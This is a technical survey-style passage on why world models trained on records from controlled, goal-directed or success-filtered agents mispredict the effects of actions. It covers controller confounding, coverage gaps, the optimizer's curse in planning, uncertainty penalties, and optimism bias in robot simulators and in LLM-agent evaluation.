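Recent models trained on controlled systems make the errors that the algebra predicts. In *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) gave Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, three weeks of records from simulated homes where a controller ran the heat pump. The model accurately forecast the next day's room temperature under the controller's plan. But when the researchers altered the planned temperature of the heating water by 6 degrees, the forecast hardly changed.

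To measure this, Amria and colleagues ran several heating plans from the same starting point and regressed the predicted differences in room temperature on the true ones. A slope of 1 is correct, and 0 means the forecasts do not follow the true response at all. Longer records from the ordinary controller made the forecasts more accurate but did not improve the slope, whereas random variation in the heating did. Without further training, Chronos-2 came close to 1 only with three weeks of records and the largest variation they tried, 24 degrees in water temperature, which few households would want.

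The data were only part of the problem. A simple linear model recovered a significant part of the heating's effect from the same undisturbed records, so they contained some information that Chronos-2 did not use. The linear model had an advantage, though, because its form was close to the simulator's.

*BuilDyn* (Koch, Krug and colleagues, 2026) compared models on a simulated building by how often they predicted the right direction of temperature change. A model trained on a year of records from an ordinary thermostat was right 76% of the time, and one trained on a year in which the heating ramped up and down was right 96% of the time. A third model, trained on many thermostat-controlled buildings, was right only 54% of the time, which suggests that varying the buildings does not make up for a lack of variety in the heating. All three figures come from a single test day.

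Some models get the direction of an effect backwards. In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network that predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on. They also built a network whose structure forces it to predict that heating warms the room, and it did about as well as the first on held-out data.

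*From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) uses a simulated insulin pump as the controller, which delivers more insulin when glucose is high or rising. When the researchers altered the background supply of insulin, several of the forecasters trained on the pump's records predicted the wrong direction of change in more than 90% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### Better control, less information

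The thermostat in the algebra responded to the outdoor temperature, so it did not counteract the coin's effect. It made that effect easier to see by steadying the room's temperature. Most thermostats respond to the room's temperature, so they counteract the coin's effect as well as the weather's.

Suppose a thermostat turns its heater up by 9 units for each degree that the room is too cold, and each unit of heating warms the room by b degrees. An extra unit from the coin then changes the room temperature by b / (1 + 9b) degrees:

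| Heater strength, b | Effect of one extra unit, thermostat off | Effect with thermostat on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 degrees | 0.091 degrees |
| 1 | 1 degree | 0.100 degrees |
| 2 | 2 degrees | 0.105 degrees |

The strongest heater has four times the effect of the weakest when the thermostat is off. Turning the thermostat on reduces the difference to about 16%, so an analyst needs far more data to tell the heaters apart. The difference would shrink further if the thermostat responded more strongly to the room's temperature.

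*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) studies how much this hinders an agent that has to learn about a linear system while controlling it. Two systems can behave identically under a controller that is optimal for only one of them. An agent that always uses that controller will never find out if it is in the other system. To find out, it must sometimes act in ways that look worse.

Liu proves that in such cases the worst-case regret, the total extra cost over T steps, grows in proportion to √T for any method, even if the agent starts with a good approximate model. If systems that look the same under the optimal controller also have the same optimal controller, the regret need not grow faster than log T. After a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, although the constants that multiply them also matter.

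An agent doesn't need information that would not change its choices. But developers who train a world model on the agent's records may want to plan for a different goal, such as heating the same house as cheaply as possible overnight. They may then need information about the house that the original thermostat did not need and that its records may not contain.

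## Actions missing from the data, and planners that choose them

A thermostat that always responds to the same weather with the same amount of heating leaves no record of what a different amount would have done. Most goal-directed behaviour leaves similar gaps, because agents choose their actions to suit the situation. Drivers brake for red lights and accelerate when they turn green. A year of their logs may include every speed, road position and pedal movement, but no case of a driver accelerating into a busy crossing on red.

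Coverage is the range of situation-action combinations in the data. It is never complete, since even ten variables with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations. Competent agents make the gaps systematic by avoiding actions they expect to go badly, so the data also lack the hazardous states that would have followed. Keeping only the successful records reduces coverage of hazards further.

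In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions. The training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the car in the prediction jumped out and reappeared somewhere safe. A planner using this model would treat the route as safe.

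The records can't correct a model's prediction for an action that nobody took. In Yu's pair of environments, that action yielded 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, yet the records were the same. The prediction therefore depends on assumptions that come from the model's design or its other training.

A model's prediction may still be right for an action missing from its data. A robot's gripper moves in much the same way all over an empty table, so a model with this assumption can predict a movement in a corner that the data doesn't cover. How much harm a gap in the data does depends on whether such assumptions hold.

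### Learning the habit instead of the effect

The benchmark *AnyGoal* tests how well current world models fill these gaps. It starts from a simple way in which a model can go wrong. If T(s'|s,a) is the true response to action a in situation s, and π is the behaviour policy, then what usually happens next is

T^π(s'|s) = Σₐ T(s'|s,a) π(a|s).

A model should learn T, but it can collapse into predicting T^π for every action. In the extreme case, the agents always take the same action π(s) in situation s, and nothing happens by chance. The collapsed model

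T̂(s,a) = T(s, π(s)), for every a,

then has zero error on the training records and on any held-out records from the same agents. Given a red light and a command to accelerate, it predicts that the car stops.

In Push-T, one of the benchmark's training tasks, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. When the expert is far from the block, it always moves towards it. In a variant called Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. This requires only ordinary movement, but in directions the expert seldom took from those positions.

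The researchers built eight variants of four training tasks and checked that only the combinations of values were new. For each factor, such as the agent's position or the block's angle, at least 95% of the values in a variant had to be typical of the training data, judged by both their distance from the average and how common similar values were. Nearly all the values also had to lie within the training range, except for angles, which have no natural endpoints. Every variant passed. A separate test joined the action and all the state variables into one vector and measured how often the variant's vectors fell where training vectors were common. A low score means that the variant combines familiar values in ways that are rare in the training data.

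To look for collapse directly, the researchers kept the situation fixed and changed the action:

S(s) = (1/n) Σ ‖φ(s,a) − φ(s,a')‖.

Here a is the recorded action, the sum runs over n substitute actions a', and φ is the model's internal representation after it receives the situation and the action. For Push-T, the nine substitutes were standing still and moving in eight directions. Models responded less to a change of action in situations where the goal tightly constrained the expert. This is consistent with collapse, but a low score doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, because in some situations changing the action really does make little difference.

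The planning results are more direct evidence. The table shows the percentage of trials in which a planner reached its goal. Every model was trained only on Push-T. In the last column, the agent has to push the block away from the usual target.

| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Push away |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 27.3 | 56.7 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 50.7 |
| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 42.0 |
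| DriftWorld | 43.3 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| IRASim | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| LeWorldModel's predictor, given the true state | 92.7 | 100.0 | 81.3 |

The first five models work from images. The last receives the exact positions and angles, and it solved Avoid-T every time. Two other predictors that received the true state succeeded in 99.3% of trials. So the missing combinations can't fully explain the failures on Avoid-T, the benchmark's leading example. Part of the problem is probably visual, because a familiar agent position and a familiar block position can together make an unfamiliar image.

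Tasks that involve contact give better evidence that gaps in coverage harm how well a model learns cause and effect. Predictors given the true state succeeded in 71% to 74% of trials at inserting a peg, their training task, but only 17% to 25% at extracting one. When the block had to sit on the target in a new orientation, their short-range prediction error was 70 to 476 times its Push-T level, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 times on Avoid-T. The largest ratio is relative to a tiny baseline error, and some of the new tasks may be harder. Free movement is much the same wherever the block is, but the result of a push depends on exactly where the agent touches the block.

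The Sensorimotor World Model did well on Avoid-T, perhaps because its training requires that the action be recoverable from the states before and after it. This requirement discourages the model from discarding the action. The model didn't solve the contact problem, though, and success fell to 32% on the reoriented block.

The data do not need to cover every combination of values if each variable depends on only a few inputs. Suppose there are ten variables, each depending on two inputs, and each input has ten possible values. The data then need to cover 100 combinations per variable, or 1,000 altogether, rather than ten billion. *AnyGoal* formalises this argument for cases where the model has already learned the separate mechanisms correctly. The paper leaves open when a model can learn them from expert records.

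Prediction error was a poor guide to planning success. DriftWorld's short-range error was 29% lower on Avoid-T than on Push-T, yet its success rate was 43% on Push-T and zero on Avoid-T. The Avoid-T error was measured on recorded runs, using the actions taken in those runs. But the planner scored 300 candidate action sequences in each of 30 rounds, which required the model to rank all of them sensibly.

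### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Choosing among many predictions creates a further error, even if each prediction is right on average. Suppose that 100 plans all have a true value of 0, and that a model estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ(x) is the probability that one estimate is below x, the probability that all 100 are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰. This reaches one half at x ≈ 2.46. The average of the highest estimate is

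∫ x · 100 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹⁹ dx ≈ 2.51,

where φ here is the density of the normal distribution. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, expects about 2.5 and gets 0.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that this disappointment is general. Let vᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ an unbiased estimate of it. Then

E[V of the chosen option] = E[max Vᵢ] ≥ max E[Vᵢ] = max vᵢ ≥ E[v of the chosen option].

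The first inequality holds because the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the averages. The second holds because the chosen option can't be better than the best one.

The size of the disappointment depends on how many options the planner compares and how similar they are. With equally good options, it rises from 1.5 for 10 options to 2.5 for 100 and 4.9 for a million. Real plans share many of their errors, so a million slight variations on one plan have the effect of far fewer independent options. Smith and Winkler confirm in their 2007 correction to the paper that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values spread apart. If one plan in the example is better than each of the other 99 by 5, the planner picks it about 99% of the time and the disappointment almost disappears.

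Poor coverage makes the curse worse because value estimates for rare actions have larger errors. Suppose that 50 actions are common in the data, each with a true value of 2 and an estimation error with standard deviation 0.2. Another 50 are rare, each with a true value of 0 and an error with standard deviation 2. On average, the highest estimate is about 2.4 among the common actions and 4.5 among the rare ones. The planner chooses a rare action more than 99% of the time, although every common action is better.

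This is model exploitation, in which the planner selects actions because the model overrates them. In this example, the planner favours rare actions because large positive errors occur mostly where data are sparse, even though the model has no bias in favour of those actions. Yu makes the related point that a model can be correct about interventions throughout its data and still fail, because an optimised policy may leave the region the data cover.

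Longer plans give errors more time to accumulate. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model knows them exactly, and the probability it gives to any set of next states is never off by more than ε. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, show that the predicted total over H steps can then be wrong by at most

H(H − 1)ε / 2.

With ε = 1%, this is 0.45 out of a maximum of 10 for a ten-step plan, and 12.25 out of 50 for a fifty-step plan.

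### Whether stronger planners exploit models more

Planners that use gradients might seem especially prone to exploiting the model's errors, because they repeatedly adjust a plan in whichever direction raises the predicted return. A sampling planner instead generates many plans at random, keeps the best and samples new ones near them.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compared the two approaches on two simulated tasks in which a robot drives to goals and avoids hazards. The main gradient-based planner started from a plan found by a small random search. Younger measured optimism as the return the model predicted for a plan minus the return the robot then received.

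Every planner was optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30. These errors are large, given that the main gradient-based planner earned an average of only 1.30 per episode on the easier task when planning 10 steps ahead. That planner was about as optimistic as the sampling planners, and Younger found no evidence that it exploited the model more than they did. A version of it without the random search was the least optimistic planner at 10 steps and the most optimistic at 20 and 30.

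This is good evidence against a special problem with gradients, at least for planners that start from a sampled plan, but it doesn't show that planners avoid exploiting a model's errors, because all the planners compared searched extensively. In the main comparison, each sampling planner tried 65,536 plans in each of six rounds before every step, with only two action dimensions, so both approaches may have found much the same errors. Younger also expects some optimism from the way the model estimates rewards beyond the planned steps, so the figure of 2 does not measure exploitation alone.

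Searching more plans did not reliably help. When the sampling planners went from 512 plans per round to 65,536, one planner's return on the easier task rose from 0.87 to 1.15. The other's fell from 0.98 to 0.94, and the share of its episodes ending in a safety violation rose from 18% to 26%. The optimiser's curse could produce this pattern, but so could chance, and both planners' returns improved on the harder task.

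The data also contained unusually many failures. On the harder task, only 329 of the 3,442 recorded runs reached the end without a violation, so the model had many examples of hazards to learn from. In 93% to 98% of each planner's violations, the model had already predicted that the plan would break the safety condition, so the planner usually had a warning but no better plan. A model trained on careful drivers might not predict such violations.

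### Making planners cautious

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, set the pattern for handling thin data. Both train several models on the same records and use them to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. MOPO then lowers the predicted reward r by an amount proportional to the uncertainty u:

penalised reward = r(s,a) − λ u(s,a).

MOReL sets a threshold instead. If the models disagree by more than that, the simulated run ends with a large penalty.

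In the example with 50 common and 50 rare actions, suppose the planner knows the standard deviation of each action's error and subtracts λ times that amount from its estimate. With λ = 1, it still picks a rare action 57% of the time. With λ = 2, this falls to about 6%, but the planner also misses rare actions that are better. If one rare action were really worth 4, twice as much as any common one, a planner with λ = 2 would pick it only about 15% of the time.

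The true size of a planner's errors is unknown, and disagreement between models is an imperfect substitute for it. Models with the same design and data may make the same wrong predictions where data is missing. Uncertainty penalties help with poor coverage, but they don't correct for biased records, because disagreement doesn't reveal hidden confounders. The icy-road log contains 5,000 fast trips, so every model in the group would learn the misleading crash rate of 5.8%, and the uncertainty penalty would be close to zero.

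More recent methods try to calibrate this caution. Seo and colleagues train several predictors and measure how much they disagree about each step, excluding disagreement caused by randomness in the world. They look at the step rather than the predicted state because the predicted state can look normal, as it did when the car jumped to safety. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, their system treats the step as a failure and learns backup actions that avoid both known hazards and unpredictable situations.

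The developers set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to limit how often a method makes a certain kind of mistake. Here it guarantees that a chosen share of familiar steps, say 95%, falls below the threshold. This limits false alarms but not how many unfamiliar hazards the method misses, because the developers have no examples of those hazards to calibrate on.

Younger takes a different precaution when estimating the rewards that come after the end of a plan. Its value function learns only from recorded actions, whereas a standard method would assume the best possible next action, which may be one that nobody tried. The training loss weights underestimates by 0.7 and overestimates by 0.3, which pushes the estimates towards the results of the better recorded actions. The precaution doesn't cover the plan itself, since the planner can still use the model to evaluate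 any sequence of actions.

### Telling a bad planner from a bad model

When a plan fails, a developer wants to know whether to improve the model or the planner. Zhu and colleagues prove that records of the system in use may not be enough to tell, however long the system runs.

In their construction, an agent makes one choice and then lands in a good state, worth c, or a bad state, worth nothing. There are three actions:

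| Action | Real chance of the good state | Chance according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0 | 0 |
| a₁ | 1 − λ/c | 0 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 |

The planner is also flawed, because it never considers a₂. It compares a₀ with a₁, which the model rates equally, and picks a₀ by default. Each time it receives nothing, as the model predicted.

With a perfect model, the same planner would have chosen a₁ and earned c − λ on average, so Zhu and colleagues attribute that much of the loss to the model. The remaining λ is the planner's share, because a better planner would have found a₂. If c = 10, the model is responsible for the whole loss when λ = 0, and the planner is when λ = 10. The records are identical for every λ from 0 to c, so any method of estimating the planner's share from them has a worst-case expected error of at least c/2, which a developer could match by always guessing c/2.

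The model in this example is perfectly accurate about every action the agent takes. Its only errors are about actions that the agent avoids because of those errors. Continued use will not expose the errors, but repeated trials of a₁ will reveal its real chance of success. Zhu and colleagues simulated 400 pairs of worlds that differed in one untried action. They identified the source of the failure 50.25% of the time from the records alone, and 100% of the time after targeted trials.

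They also propose a rule for deciding when to trust a model's recommendation. A planner departs from its usual behaviour only if

S − B − ξ > 0,

where S is the estimated advantage of the new plan, B is a bound on the model's error for this comparison, and ξ allows for error in computing S. If a plan looks 5 better, with B = 3 and ξ = 1, the planner accepts it. With B = 4.5, it keeps its usual behaviour and the developer tests the model further. The rule sets the error against what is at stake, because a tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly equal plans, while a large one may not matter if the plans are far apart.

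Over 11,520 decisions in small simulated worlds, the rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on language-model agents that call software tools, with a world model that proposed changes to the agent's action and predicted their consequences. For an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, average success over three benchmarks was 63.5% without the world model, 50.8% when the agent accepted every proposal, and 91.6% when it used the rule to choose which to accept.

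B is hard to obtain. For the small worlds, Zhu and colleagues derive a bound that holds for all later plans, but it requires trials of every action in every state. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the plan's advantage, so halving the advantage roughly quadruples the trials. For the tool-using agents, they calibrate B on past requests, which works only while new requests resemble the old ones. A planner that proposes untried actions is likely to break that condition, and a developer who can't safely try those actions has no direct way to restore it.

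## Records kept because the outcome was good

A model can be wrong even about an action that agents tried hundreds of times. Suppose a robot attempts a grasp 1,000 times and succeeds 200 times. If the developers delete the failures, the dataset holds 200 attempts, all successful, and a model fitted to it predicts that the grasp always works.

Deleting failures makes sense when developers want a robot to copy the recorded actions. Suppose a log has 100 attempts with each of two grasps, one that works 20% of the time and one that works 60%. A robot that copies the whole log succeeds 40% of the time. The successes are 20 attempts with the worse grasp and 60 with the better one, so a robot that copies only these uses the better grasp three times out of four and succeeds 50% of the time.

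A world model fitted to the same 80 records learns that both grasps always work. The only remaining evidence that one grasp is better is how often each appears, and a world model doesn't use this evidence because it takes the action as given. *MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes robot datasets as dominated by successes, with failures rare, filtered out or absent.

### What the filter does to the model

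Let G be the event that a run ends well enough for the developers to keep it. If the ending depends on earlier events only through the state s' that the action leads to, Bayes' rule gives

P(s' | s, a, G) = T(s'|s,a) · P(G|s') / P(G|s,a).

Here T is the true response to the action, P(G|s') is the chance that a run ends well once it has reached s', and P(G|s,a) is the average of that chance over all the states the action might lead to. The filter makes results that tend to lead to success more common in the data. For the difficult grasp, the learned probability of success is 0.2 × 1 / 0.2 = 1, so the model predicts that the grasp always succeeds, when it actually succeeds only 20% of the time.

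Keeping only successful runs distorts the record of every step in a long run. Suppose a robot carries a cup for 20 steps, has a 5% chance of a slip at each step, and recovers from half of its slips. The cup arrives with probability 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. If the developers keep only the runs in which it arrives, the recorded slip rate falls to 0.025 / 0.975, or 2.6% per step, and every recorded slip ends in a recovery. A model fitted to these runs still predicts slips, so its videos may look realistic, but it predicts that the cup always arrives.

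Some developers keep the failures but repeat the successes. If each success appears w times and the true success rate is p, then

learned success rate = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of success, p / (1 − p), by w.

| True success rate | Successes repeated five times | Only successes kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 100% |
| 5% | 20.8% | 100% |
| 20% | 55.6% | 100% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 100% |
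| 90% | 97.8% | 100% |

Repetition leaves these success rates in the right order, but it can still change a decision. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with 20% probability and otherwise pays nothing, while a safe action always pays 5. The gamble is worth 2 on average. If each success appears five times in the training data, the gamble's estimated value rises to about 5.6, so a planner that uses the model will choose the gamble.

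If an analyst knows that a record was repeated w times, they can correct for the repetition by giving each copy a weight of 1/w. They can't correct for deleted records using only the records that remain. The votive tablets at Samothrace, for example, commemorated people who had survived storms at sea, but not those who had drowned. A count of the discarded attempts would at least put bounds on the estimate.

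The filter does not harm predictions for actions whose results involve no chance. If an action always leads to the same state, every surviving record of it shows that state. But if that state always means failure, the filter removes every record of the action, which leaves a gap in the data.

### A simulator trained on repeated successes

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a world model to estimate how well a language-model agent would perform without running it. The model learned from logs of other agents on four benchmarks, including a simulated shopping site and a text game about household tasks. Those agents succeeded in only 3.5% to 12.5% of their runs, depending on the dataset. To counter this imbalance, the researchers included each successful run five times in the training data, which raises the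 share of successes to between 15% and 42%.

In the household game, an agent looking for an apple may open the right cupboard first by luck. Repeating such runs in the training data would make the model overestimate how often that cupboard contains an apple.

Liu and colleagues removed several other parts of their method to see how much each one mattered, but they did not report a version without the repetition, so the effect of the repetition is unknown. The model's estimates were much too high, as the table shows for one agent per benchmark. The last two columns are for a version of the agent that acted at random.

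| Benchmark | Agent's real score | Model's estimate | Real score, random actions | Model's estimate, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (answering questions) | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

Repetition can't explain all of this. It would turn a true success rate of 15.3% into about 47%, which is close to the ALFWorld estimate for the agent itself. But it would leave a rate of zero at zero. Random actions failed in all 72 real episodes, yet the model gave them a score of 0.541.

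Other features of the method could raise the scores. For ALFWorld, training for the model's reward predictor gives successes up to 50 times the weight of failures. The published algorithm also scores a simulated run by its highest value at any step, so a run can score well even if it ends badly.

The researchers wanted to rank agents rather than predict their success rates, and they acknowledge that a good ranking does not show that the values are right. The rank correlation between estimated and real scores was between 0.67 and 0.90 across six comparisons, although five of the six had only five points each. The inflated scores would matter more to a developer who took 0.541 to mean that an agent succeeds about half the time.

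### Goals pursued and goals reached

A retention rule that depends only on the situation and the action leaves the dynamics intact. It multiplies the probability of every possible result by the same factor, which then cancels:

T(s'|s,a) K(s,a) / Σ T(s''|s,a) K(s,a) = T(s'|s,a),

where the sum runs over all possible results s''. If a laboratory deletes every attempt to lift a glass, its dataset no longer covers glasses, but its records of other objects are as accurate as before.

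An agent's goal can act as a filter of this harmless type. *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* (Qiu, Zheng and Zhang, 2024) treats the subgoals behind a person's or robot's behaviour as selection variables. In its example, somebody who wants a picnic goes shopping and then drives to the park, while somebody who wants to see a film looks up what is on and buys tickets. The actions bring about the subgoal, so records of people with one subgoal contain only some of the possible actions. The weather, by contrast, is a confounder, because it influences what people do and they can't influence it.

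Qiu and colleagues distinguish confounders from selection variables using arrows from cause to effect. If s is the situation and a the action, then c is a confounder when s ← c → a, and g is a selection variable when s → g ← a. They prove that the next state is independent of a selection variable once s and a are known. For example, if we know that somebody drove to the park, learning that they wanted a picnic doesn't help us predict where the car is. This need not hold for a confounder. Even if we know how fast a car was going, learning that the road was icy helps us predict a crash.

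They also propose a way to tell a confounder from a selection variable in data. The situation and the action should be uncorrelated among cases with the same value of a confounder, but correlated among cases with the same value of a selection variable. This test assumes that the situation has no direct influence on the action, which is questionable for a robot that computes its movements from camera images. For such a robot, the situation and the action would be correlated even among cases with the same value of a confounder.

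The proof that selection leaves the dynamics intact applies to a subgoal that depends on the current situation and action. It doesn't apply if the selection depends on what happens next. Suppose 100 people drive to the park for a picnic and rain stops 30 from having one. Records of everyone who set out give the correct 30% risk, but records of everyone who had a picnic suggest there is no risk. So developers can safely select runs by the goal the agent pursued, as long as they keep the runs in which the agent didn't reach it.

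### Luck in earlier methods

Researchers met this problem in planning before they studied it in world models. Qiu and colleagues point out a parallel between their selection variables and the role of reward in control as inference, which Sergey Levine reviewed in a 2018 tutorial. This approach supposes that a run went well and asks which actions the agent probably took. Taken literally, the calculation changes the dynamics as well as the actions, because good luck is another likely reason for a good result. An action with no immediate reward then has the value

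log Σ T(s'|s,a) exp V(s'),

where V(s') is the value of the next state. The usual value is the plain average, Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'). For the gamble that pays 10 with a probability of 20%, the plain average is 2, but the formula with the logarithm gives 8.4. The safe action is worth 5 either way, so an agent that uses the logarithm gambles. Levine's tutorial warns of this risk-seeking behaviour and describes a remedy, which is to hold T at its true value and infer only the actions.

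Return-conditioned policies have a related problem. Such a policy learns from logs to predict which action an agent took, given the situation and the total reward that followed. A user then asks it for a high reward. Suppose a log contains gambles and safe actions, and every run that earned 10 was a gamble. A policy asked for 10 will always gamble, and will earn an average of 2. Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba described this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). Their method groups similar runs and replaces each run's reward with the group's average, so that the policy doesn't mistake luck for skill.

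The example also shows a limit to filtering data before copying it. Keeping only successes helped the robot with two grasps because every success was worth the same. If developers keep only the runs with the highest rewards, they may favour risky actions over good ones.

### Testing robot simulators for optimism

Optimism bias is a world model's tendency to predict success for actions that in fact fail. Yang and colleagues define it as

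OB = P(the predicted video shows success | the action fails in reality).

To measure it, the researchers start with a sequence of robot movements that completed a task and alter it so that it should fail. They use six alterations. One halves the hand's joint commands from 40% of the way through, so that the object should slip. Another reduces those commands almost to zero while the robot carries the object, so that it should fall. A third makes the arm overshoot. The model predicts one video for the original movements and another for the altered ones, both from the same first image. Some models take text instead of joint commands, so for those the researchers describe the failure in a sentence.

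An AI judge then compares late frames from the two videos. If the object ends up in much the same place or state in both, the judge counts the model as biased. The table gives the results for all 12 configurations. "GR1" marks models trained further on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot, and "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Input | Ordinary tasks completed | Altered actions with a changed outcome |
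|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Joint commands | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 14B | Joint commands | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Joint commands | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Joint commands | 92% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Joint commands | 68% | 17.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Joint commands | 54% | 15.4% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76% | 30.8% |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 58% | 87.2% |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 92% | 56.4% |
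| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 56.4% |
| WanX | Text | 70% | 46.2% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 35.9% |

Kling completed every ordinary task but reflected only about a third of the failures, so a model can do well on ordinary tasks and still be optimistic. In all three pairs of models that differ only in size, the larger model reflected fewer failures. Nearly all the scores in the last column are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 clips per configuration. If so, the gaps are 14 clips for DreamDojo, four for DreamDojo-GR1 and about one for Cosmos-GR1. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't fix the problem, but weaker evidence that it makes the problem worse.

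Human annotators found an even wider spread between models. They judged DreamDojo 2B to be biased in 83.3% of its clips (25 of 30) and Wan 2.1 in 3.4% (1 of 29). Sampling error alone can't explain this difference. They also recorded how often the altered video still showed the task succeeding, which is closer to the definition of optimism bias. The rate was 60% for DreamDojo 2B and zero for Wan 2.1.

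However, another table in the paper gives these rates as 23.3% for DreamDojo 2B and 50% for Wan 2.1, which reverses their order. The AI judge's scores support the original order, since they show Wan 2.1 reflecting more failures than any other model.

The comparison is also uneven because the models received different kinds of input. DreamDojo had to predict from a list of joint commands that the hand would let go, whereas Wan 2.1 received this information in a sentence. Cosmos-GR1 14B, which the researchers tested with both kinds of input, reflected 15.4% of failures from joint commands and 30.8% from text. The type of input probably accounts for some of the spread.

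Some of the sentences do not describe a failure. One has the robot overshoot an object "before correcting its position to grasp it", and another has it hold an apple at an awkward angle and put it in the crate. A model that shows success after such a prompt is following it. The annotators judged Happy Horse biased in every clip with these two alterations, and in 40% of clips where the text described the robot letting go too early.

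The judge's criterion also seems to count insensitivity to actions as optimism. DreamDojo 14B completed only 18% of ordinary tasks, yet the judge counted it as biased for 87% of altered actions. Few of those videos can have shown a false success if the model seldom showed a real one. More likely, altering the commands made little visible difference, and the task failed with both the original and the altered commands. Such insensitivity is still a serious fault in a simulator.

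### Overrating weak policies

Optimism bias matters most when developers use a simulator to compare policies. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p in reality, and the simulator turns a share f of its failures into successes. The simulated success rate is then

p + f(1 − p).

When f = 50%, half of failures appear as successes, so a policy with a true success rate of 10% appears to succeed 55% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% appears to succeed 90% of the time. The weaker policy's rate rises more because it fails more often, and the gap between the two shrinks from 70 points to 35. If f is the same for every policy, a high correlation like the one in *WoVR+* can't rule out this error.

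Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *GroundedDream* when they ran successive versions of a robot policy on three tasks, both in learned world models and in a conventional physics simulator that served as ground truth. Ctrl-World, an existing world model for robots, and the researchers' own model before they applied their new training method both overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions of the policy. After that training, their model's estimates were much closer to the true rates.

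A classifier labelled each simulated video as a success or failure, and its errors also inflate the scores of weak policies. On 500 videos with known outcomes, it labelled 24 of 224 failures as successes and missed 8 of 276 successes. At those error rates, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would score about 19%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 88%. But the same classifier was used for all the world models, so its errors can't explain why two of the models overestimated success more than the third.

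The more accurate model also produced better policies. Liu and colleagues trained a policy by trial and error inside each model and then tested it on a real robot, with 50 trials on each of four tasks. Training in the original model raised the average success rate by 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for the improved model. The improved model was also better at predicting where objects would be, so less optimism may not explain the whole gain.

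### Whether missing failures cause the bias

Both robotics papers suggest that optimism comes from training mainly on successes. The formula for selection on outcomes proves that this happens when an action's result depends on chance, but it doesn't directly cover the tests in *MIRABENCH*. In those tests, an altered action is supposed to fail every time, so P(G|s,a) is zero. A dataset of successes therefore has no record of the action, and the model has to extrapolate from other actions.

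Yang and colleagues suggest that a model does this by predicting what usually follows from the first image, with only a weak adjustment for the action. *AnyGoal* looked for a similar collapse, in which a model predicts the same future whatever the agent does. If nearly all the training videos end in success, such a model predicts success for every action.

The closest thing to a test of this explanation compares DreamDojo before and after training on GR-1 recordings, which Yang and colleagues describe as success-only. The smaller model reflected 23.1% of failures after the training, down from 48.7%, as the explanation predicts, but the larger model stayed at 12.8%. The extra training also changed much else, raising both models' completion rate on ordinary tasks from under a fifth to 92%. A fair test would give another copy of each model the same amount of training on recordings that include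 failures.

Robot recordings can't be the only source of optimism, because some of the Wan models showed it too, and none of them were trained on robot data. Given a description of a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, Wan 2.2 produced a convincing video of the robot lifting it. Perhaps the internet videos these models learned from also show mostly successes, or perhaps the models are bad at following descriptions of failure.

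*GroundedDream* provides some evidence that adding failures helps. Its developers added runs by imperfect policies, including failed ones, and trained the model on its own earlier predictions so that it would learn to cope with its errors. The share of comparisons in which the model scored a successful action sequence above a failed one rose from 71.2% to 79.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Because the two changes were made together, the failures may account for only part of the gain. Then training the model to match whole recorded runs raised the figure to 84.9%.

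Including failed runs in the data was not enough by itself to improve the model's score. Training the same starting model on the same data with Self Forcing, an existing method, gave scores of 68.5% to 70.2%, slightly below the original model. Self Forcing trains a model to imitate another model's videos, which may explain why the model learned so little from the recorded failures.

Whether to collect failed runs or apply a repair for optimism bias, such as CureWM, depends on the cause. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on equally many records of the same actions, with the failures removed from one set, then compare their predictions for actions that sometimes fail and actions that always fail. Neither paper includes this test. The formula predicts a large difference for actions that sometimes fail, but for actions that always fail, the result would depend on how each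 model extrapolates.

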